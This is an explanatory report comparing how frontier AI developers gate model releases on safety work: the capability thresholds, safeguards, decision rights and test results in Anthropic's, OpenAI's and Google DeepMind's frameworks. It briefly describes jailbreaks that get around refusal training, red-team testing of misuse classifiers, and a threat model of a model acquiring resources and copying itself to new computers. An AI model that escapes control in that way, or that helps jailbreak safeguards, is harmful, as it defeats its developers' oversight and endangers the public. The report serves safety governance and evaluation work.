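# Release gates and parallel safety work: when must safety come before an AI model is deployed?

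## What gates and parallel tracks are

Companies that build the most capable AI models work to make each model more capable. They also try to learn whether it could do serious harm and to make that harm less likely. This safety work and the capability work rarely finish at the same time. A company may have a model ready to sell while its testers are still checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or while its engineers are still building the filters that would block such a request. The company then has to decide whether to delay the release until the safety work is finished.

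A gate is a rule, set in advance, that forbids a step such as release until the developer has met stated safety conditions. A parallel track is safety work that runs beside development and release on its own schedule and does not hold them up. If the safety work runs late, a gate delays the release, whereas a parallel track lets people use the model while the work continues. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, includes parallel-track work among its safety goals, such as developing a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that would outdo the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. It describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, "rather than being hard commitments".

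Most gates in AI are if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguards Y in place before doing Z." X is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers the stronger requirements. Y is whatever lowers the risk from a capable model, such as misuse filters, limits on access, monitoring, and protection against theft. Z is the step that the gate guards. Because the commitment is conditional, a company can make it years before it has a dangerous model, and its weaker models don't need the safeguards. But someone has to find out whether a model can do X, so every such commitment depends on an unconditional rule that the developer will test its models in time.

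Holden Karnofsky gave a worked example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance above 10 percent. If a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get the advice. The developer may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

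### The steps a gate can guard

Release is only one of the steps in a model's life, and the work that has to come first differs from step to step.

The earliest gate is on further training. Thieves can steal a model before its release, so some protections have to be in place before a dangerous model exists. For a model that could raise the risk of bioweapons, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called for strong information security before a developer builds it, and for monitoring and restrictions on use before deployment. A developer that fell short on security would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models of that kind.

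The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, held that a developer that can't prevent its model from helping with bioweapons should keep it from its own staff too. A model can also be dangerous without an ill-intentioned user. METR gave the example of a model that could acquire resources, copy itself to new computers and adapt to conditions there. For such a model, METR suggested extremely secure settings or a pause in development.

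In a limited release, the developer makes the model available only to selected users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* credits the episode with raising the US administration's concern about the safety of frontier models. Misuse filters can be weaker in a limited release because the developer knows who the users are. A general release, to the public or to any paying customer, requires much stronger filters. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, can get around the refusals, and some of the millions of users will look for them.

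Publishing a model's weights is the most far-reaching form of release, because anyone who has them can undo the refusal training and the developer cannot recall the copies. Karnofsky therefore sees a case for a separate commitment never to publish the weights of a model past the weapons threshold. He does not consider the question settled, because open models bring large benefits, and some risks might justify tighter controls on a company's own service but not the loss of those benefits.

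A single company can set all these gates at different heights, or leave some of them out.

### From responsible scaling to the Seoul commitments

The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team proposed that AI developers "gate scaling on concrete evaluations", where scaling means the step-by-step increase in what models can do. A developer adopting a responsible scaling policy would write down which test results would make it unsafe to continue, and which protections it was relying on until then. It would also explain how it would catch early warnings, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where danger appeared.

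METR acknowledged that much depends on that "if", because the science of such tests was very new and nobody could be sure of building ones that caught real warnings without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. In some scenarios, it allowed, a developer might continue past its own limits if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

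Anthropic was the first major company to adopt such a policy, on September 19, 2023, and credited the Alignment Research Center with the suggestion. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, or RSP, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both, whenever it could build a model but could not follow the safety procedures for that model's level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government's safety summit that autumn, describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The higher levels covered systems that did not exist, so Anthropic left their requirements largely open and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

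OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a first, "beta" Preparedness Framework. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before and after safeguards. Its two gates used the scores for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. A model that scored high could therefore be developed further but not released. A model could pass either gate if OpenAI improved the safeguards or found the model weaker than it had feared. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024.

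Governments then sought a shared commitment to the practice. On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each would develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could achieve that, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. On paper, this is a gate on training as well as release. Yet each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and could change its approach if it explained the change publicly.

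Karnofsky's paper came out that September. He had worked with METR on the idea the year before, and he argued for it as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. People who expect them soon get real protections soon, while those who expect them late or never agree to little more than some testing. He thought the commitments would also help companies plan, because a forecast of when models will reach a threshold is also a deadline for the safeguards. Like METR, he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous ability in a given model.

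### How many companies have a framework

Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of them as having published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared every public version of these documents. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published nothing of the kind. IBM has summarized its existing practices, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on devices.

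A framework does not always contain a gate. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both, and Cohere had neither. These figures predate February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced some of its hard commitments with public goals.

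The documents have still gained legal weight. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep one and send each update to the EU's AI Office. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks, though fuller than before, had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. Of the changes Zhu traced between versions, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment.

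### Iterative deployment

The case for letting some safety work follow release developed mostly at OpenAI. In 2019 the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, but it later came to think that this kind of caution rested on a mistaken picture of how AI would develop. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains why. If AI were going to leap from toy problems to world-changing power in one moment, developers could only practice for that moment, and it would make sense to do so by treating today's systems with outsized caution. But if AI improves through a long series of increasingly useful systems, developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. They see how people really misuse a model, and society has time to adjust. This approach is called iterative deployment, and OpenAI draws a strong conclusion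 from it: "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In OpenAI's *Our Principles*, from 2026, chief executive Sam Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and described the strategy that came out of it as one of the most important things the company had figured out.

The argument is right that no test before release can show what millions of people will try, but it also depends on two conditions. First, lessons from one model have to carry over to the next, and OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Second, the harm done while learning has to be small enough to recover from, which is plausible for a wave of AI-written scams but much less so for a pandemic. Karnofsky drew nearly the same boundary when discussing if-then commitments. He thought they suited dangers that developers can feasibly prevent in advance, and that risks which build up through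 many smaller incidents might be better handled by noticing them and reacting.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where the doctrine puts the burden of proof. He argued, Fortune (2025) reported, that the company's post subtly favors releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under a gate, by contrast, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and doubt counts against release. This difference matters a great deal when test results are ambiguous, as they often are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

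### Which work before which step

Those releases combined elements of both designs. The companies put the extra safeguards in place first and continued studying the danger afterwards. The written policies are also mixed. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework opens by crediting the company's experience with iterative deployment, then sets two gates. The 2025 post defending iterative deployment refers readers to the same framework for deployment criteria. It also says that some future models may be released only to trusted users, or kept inside the company while it releases tools those models have built. Anthropic says it hoped its first RSP would be a "forcing function" that made staff build safeguards faster by requiring them for launch. It now hopes to get the same effect from published goals, which do not block launches.

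Calling a company a gatekeeper or a believer in parallel tracks therefore does little to predict what it will do with its next model. It is more useful to ask, for each piece of safety work, which step has to wait for it. Protecting the weights does little good once they have been stolen, so that protection belongs before the end of training. A filter against bioweapons requests need not be in place until people outside the company get access, provided that the staff who use the model earlier are few and closely watched. Studying how the public misuses a model cannot begin until the public has it, so a rule requiring all such study before general release would forbid general release.

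## What a written gate contains

A written gate has to specify the capability threshold that triggers it, the safeguards it requires, the step it blocks, who decides, and what happens if the developer falls short. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have specified these quite differently. Anthropic's last Responsible Scaling Policy built on gates was version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026.

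| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Critical: helps experts create a dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
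| Cyber threshold | None, only continuing study | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI-research threshold | Does the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher level: about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | High: like a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Higher level: does the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |
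| Safeguards | ASL-3 standards for security and deployment; ASL-4 left open | High standard, with examples; Critical standard left open | Recommended security levels; other measures chosen case by case |
| Step blocked | Deployment, and training of equally or more capable models | High: release, and some internal use. Critical: further development too | External release; for AI research, also high-risk internal use. Inadequate security can block development |
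| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| If the developer falls short | Interim measures; failing those, withdrawal, deletion of weights or a pause in training | High: no release. Critical: a halt to development | No release; no procedure for withdrawing a model or pausing training |

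### The threshold

All three companies worry about a model that helps people without specialist training make a biological weapon. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (its example was an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, where "counterfactual" means the novice would not otherwise have had that help. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

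Each of these definitions needs a baseline for what attackers could do without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed attackers had funding and up to a year to work. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, a series of releases could together give attackers a great deal of help without any single release crossing the threshold.

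The three companies leave the required size of the effect to judgement, and none has said how much better a novice would have to do. Karnofsky, in a worked example, set the bar at a chance of success above roughly 10 percent. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would make it act, and planned to share the list with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Google DeepMind refers to "reference scenarios" without describing them. It also has a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm, but it doesn't define "significant" or "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

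The companies differ more on cyberattacks. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in version 2.2. It promised to study the matter with experts, to test models before or after deployment, and to consider phased or tiered access, but a bad result did not trigger any required safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can attack "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish, or can automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can automatically find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Applying these thresholds requires judgment about what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model that the company placed at the Critical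 level.

The AI-research thresholds concern a less direct danger. A model that speeds up AI research could lead to new abilities faster than a developer can test for them or build safeguards. The companies define these thresholds partly by comparison with their own staff. Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers, as they worked in 2024, a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

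The higher research thresholds are numerical, and Anthropic explained how it calculated its own. Effective compute is a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 it grew each year by a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after the main training, or about 35 in total. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. This result depends heavily on the factor of 3, which was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had put it at 2, the same rule would have given a threshold of about 550, and at 4 it would have given about 2,200.

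OpenAI's Critical research threshold is weak in a different way, because the company could be sure it had been crossed only after much of the acceleration in research had happened. The threshold is a jump like the one from the company's o1 model to its o3 model, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator. It therefore added a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but gave no test for it.

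Developers also differ in how they handle doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI leaves room for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds somewhat below its Critical Capability Levels, so that a model does not reach a dangerous level between full assessments.

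### The safeguards it demands

Anthropic divided its ASL-3 safeguards into a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights and a deployment standard to protect against misuse. A model that reached the biological threshold had to meet both. A model that reached the lower AI-research threshold had to meet only the security standard, but Anthropic also had to argue in writing that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own and reduced them to acceptable levels.

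To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria. The central one was a test by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. Anthropic set no minimum hours or pass mark for this test, reasoning that a suitable pass mark depends on the other defenses. This is fair, because a filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred might be good enough if staff notice and block the user within minutes, but far too weak if nobody is watching.

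The security standard was more specific about which attackers it covered. It included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but excluded governments that target Anthropic in particular and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work, but a company could reach that staffing level and still have its model weights stolen.

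OpenAI lists security practices that it will require for every High model, such as strict access limits and independent audits. For misuse, it sets out three kinds of claim that could justify a release: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people who have access are trustworthy. The company must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. For each deployment, it chooses the safeguards and how to measure whether they work. Its long tables of possible safeguards are only examples, and it does not commit to using any of them. The final standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

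Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on a scale from the research organization RAND. It recommends a strengthened level 2 for its biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, and level 4 for one that can replace a research team. The company can accept a lower level if it judges that protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Its procedure for preventing misuse has staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

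The written gates are incomplete for the most dangerous models. Anthropic had not written its ASL-4 standards when it published version 2.2, and OpenAI had no standard for Critical models. Leaving these standards open was defensible while such models did not exist, because the best protections may depend on future research. But a company may then have to write the requirement when it already has a model that needs to meet it.

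### The step it blocks

Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic could not deploy a model that required ASL-3 safeguards, or keep storing its weights as usual, until it had those safeguards or an equivalent. It also could not train another model of comparable or greater ability until it met the security standard. But it could continue training without meeting the deployment standard, because the public can misuse a model only after release. For staff and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic replaced intensive red-teaming with access controls and monitoring.

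OpenAI's two thresholds block different steps because the harm can begin at different times. OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that opens a "qualitatively new" route with "no ready precedent". Terrorists can already try to use known pathogens, and a High model would help more of them succeed, but only if they can use the model or steal it. OpenAI can therefore contain most of this danger by protecting the weights and delaying release until the misuse safeguards are good enough.

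A Critical model could do great harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems that a model with Critical cyber abilities might be used to hack. A model that fully automates AI research would do so inside the company, and advances could come too fast for the company to oversee, even if it never sold the model. In biology, OpenAI fears a new agent that could kill millions of people and that society has few defenses against, so one theft or one malicious employee might be enough to cause that harm. OpenAI therefore wants protection during development against insiders, outsiders and the model itself. It promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

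Some of OpenAI's requirements for High models also apply before release. The company requires security controls during development and, for cyber abilities, safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use. For AI research, security controls are the only specific requirement it lists at the High level.

Google DeepMind's requirements apply mainly to external release. The company does not require misuse safeguards to be ready before internal use or further development, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. For models with dangerous AI-research abilities, it also requires a review before high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Only the security condition applies to further development, and the company can meet it in the flexible ways described above. If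 its reviewers accept the risk, the company may also give a model to a few trusted testers without first doing the full capability assessment.

### Who decides

Under Anthropic's RSP 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with reducing catastrophic risk, made the decision. They received a report on the model's abilities and, if the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, another on whether those were in place. The policy had no rule for resolving a disagreement between them, but the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which suggests that both had to agree.

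If they decided to go ahead, they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before acting. Both bodies could then object, but neither could veto a particular release, apart from whatever ordinary powers a board has over its chief executive. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. Anthropic also promised that an outside party would review it about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its main procedures. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the later policy has, since April 2026, given the trust the power to request outside review of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

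OpenAI has a longer approval chain. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, then decides. It can overrule the group and accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can act without waiting for the group's advice, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

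The two companies also differ in who can rewrite the gate. Anthropic's chief executive needed the board's approval to change the policy. At OpenAI, a change goes through the same process as a release. The advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. That would make the gate harder to open under commercial pressure, but the effect would be smaller than it seems if leadership could still choose the group's members every year. Requiring the board to approve the release of High models, instead of only letting it reverse a release afterwards, would be a stronger check.

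Outsiders cannot tell from Google DeepMind's framework who decides whether to release a model. Version 2 named three internal councils. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 kept that phrase and added a one-paragraph governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The section names no council or officer and does not specify who prevails if reviewers and executives disagree. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes much of the update but calls this section thin. The company may well have clear internal rules, but if it released a model against its reviewers' advice, outsiders could not use the framework to show that it had broken a rule.

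### What happens if the developer falls short

Under Anthropic's plan, if the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to build but gave "the same level of assurance". Anthropic might block some of the model's responses, switch to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, or make its monitoring more sensitive. Of the measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that disrupted customers least. To protect the model's weights, it might move them to an isolated network.

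If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to replace the model with one below the threshold or, where security was the problem, to delete the weights. It also promised to pause training any model that was becoming equally capable. It said such steps "should rarely be necessary", given the interim options. The policy therefore relied heavily on interim measures being as good as the standard they replaced, and it left that judgment to the same two people who decided on releases. They had to share the plan with the board and the trust.

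OpenAI's advisers can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a different kind of deployment, such as release to a smaller group of users. Their recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Development of a Critical model, however, has to halt. OpenAI does not explain what would happen if a model already in use later turned out to be Critical.

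Google DeepMind's framework requires reviewers to find the residual risk acceptable before an external release. It provides for updating the safety case after release if new evidence comes in, but sets no conditions for withdrawing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones.

### How outside raters scored the frameworks

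The most detailed assessment comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They judged twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

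Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, the median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, so these percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. A company would score well if it made strong promises and ignored them, and badly if its practices were careful but its document was vague. They gave credit for the presence of a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are for versions 2.2 and 3.0 of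 their frameworks, which both companies revised in 2026.

A Future of Life Institute panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. It gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. SaferAI's rating put the three in the same order, although Anthropic had replaced its gates by the time of the panel's grades. The institute's four headings for judging frameworks match SaferAI's four parts, so the two ratings probably share assumptions, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They differ on Meta, which SaferAI placed one point above Google DeepMind and the panel placed slightly below it. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences from other ratings to their own focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind's text relied more on discretionary wording.

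Both groups want measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a proper numerical target for its misuse safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts may succeed. They also found that no company had stated its risk tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. OpenAI had defined severe harm but had not said what probability of it would be acceptable. A reader of its framework therefore cannot tell whether the company must be 60 percent or 99 percent sure that its safeguards will hold before it releases a model.

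The developers reply that the science is too immature for such precision. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a safety buffer, so that a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute and still be below the danger level. In a review a year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its methods could not predict so precisely, so it had relied on rough estimates. It then removed the number, and it stopped specifying its tests in the policy because the most accurate ones changed too often. Google DeepMind likewise warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

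In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower AI-research threshold, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings its own complexities.

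This argument is a good reply to the demand for exact thresholds, because a threshold that nobody can measure against only hides the judgement involved, as Anthropic's 1,000-fold threshold partly did. It is a weaker excuse for a company not saying how much risk it would accept. A company can state its tolerance before it can measure the risk well, and outsiders would then notice if it later raised the figure.

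Immature science does not explain unclear decision rights, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, audit departments and board committees. In Stelling and colleagues' scores, the companies' best governance provisions combined would score 75 percent, but the median company scores 20. For risk analysis, where new methods may be necessary, the best provisions combined would score only 39. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent on governance and could improve that by naming the bodies that approve its releases, as it did in February 2025.

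## How test results decide whether a gate opens

No developer can directly measure whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because that would mean letting a novice try. Testers instead measure abilities that should accompany that one, such as answering hard virology questions, and someone then has to decide what the scores mean. The conclusion also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and how much margin for error they allowed, so two careful companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

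### From a score to a verdict

The easiest capability tests to run are multiple-choice questions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge they cover as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore decent evidence that a model is safe, but a high score doesn't establish that it is dangerous. Google also uses open-ended questions graded by experts, and exercises in which experts work through an attack stage by stage and compare the model's help with what they could find online. An uplift trial measures the danger more directly, because it compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Google considered early results from one such trial, in which Panoplia Laboratories studied how well novices did physical laboratory work with language models or with only the internet.

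Testers look at more than the finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company also tested "helpful-only" versions, which lacked the safeguards and the training to refuse harmful requests. A refusal can hide knowledge that a jailbreak would later expose. Anthropic also tested several snapshots from different points in training. Some did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company counted the best score any snapshot reached.

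Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, can change a score a great deal. Testers can give the model tools, more time to reason, or more attempts. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent try, it has a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in twelve. Twelve attempts are a fair test of what a hacker could do with the model, since a hacker can usually see which attempt worked. They are a less fair test of what a novice could do in a laboratory, since the novice would receive twelve different sets of instructions and couldn't tell which was right. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' elicitation practices. One developer reported results from twelve attempts at hacking challenges but often from only one attempt at self-improvement tests. Others mentioned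 no elicitation techniques or had reported no dangerous-capability tests.

The developer then has to allow for models improving between rounds of testing, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. In its first framework, from 2024, Google aimed to test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. This schedule only works if abilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google also tests after an exceptional jump.

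If a model has reached the threshold, or might have, the developer examines its safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates tests of what the safeguards cover from tests of how well they resist attack, and uses both kinds for cyber misuse and for chemical and biological misuse. Finally, developers judge the residual risk, usually in words. Google DeepMind's framework has included explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable since version 3, and the company judged Gemini 3 Pro "acceptable for deployment". Anthropic described the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that led to catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". Neither company gave a probability for its phrase, so outsiders can't check later whether the judgment was right.

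### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

A test can show that a model is dangerous, show that it is not, or do neither. Developers call the first result "ruling in" and the second "ruling out". The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported thresholds for both in its biological tests. Scores between the two thresholds are inconclusive, and a written gate needs a rule for models with such scores. Google DeepMind labels such a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level) and applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic's rule was to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold.

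Anthropic first had to use that rule in May 2025. Earlier that year, it had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards but expected that a model soon might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it began preparing them in advance. When Claude Opus 4 was ready, the biological tests included expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire bioweapons. Another test measured whether the model could evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), the company could not rule out that the model could give the degree of help that calls for ASL-3.

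On May 22, Anthropic announced that Opus 4 would have ASL-3 safeguards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It released the companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 standard. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but had ruled out the need for anything stronger. It would keep testing, and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

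Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action". A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. Someone trying to misuse or steal the model would face the same safeguards either way, but Anthropic could still withdraw them from a model it only treated as ASL-3 if later tests cleared it. The word "precautionary" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because Anthropic's own policy required ASL-3 once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

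The main new defense was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker repeatedly extract long chains of weapons instructions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. To catch jailbreaks that got past the classifiers, Anthropic used a bug bounty program and slower, more thorough analysis of past conversations. It also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. The weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit would make it hard to copy them out before anyone noticed.

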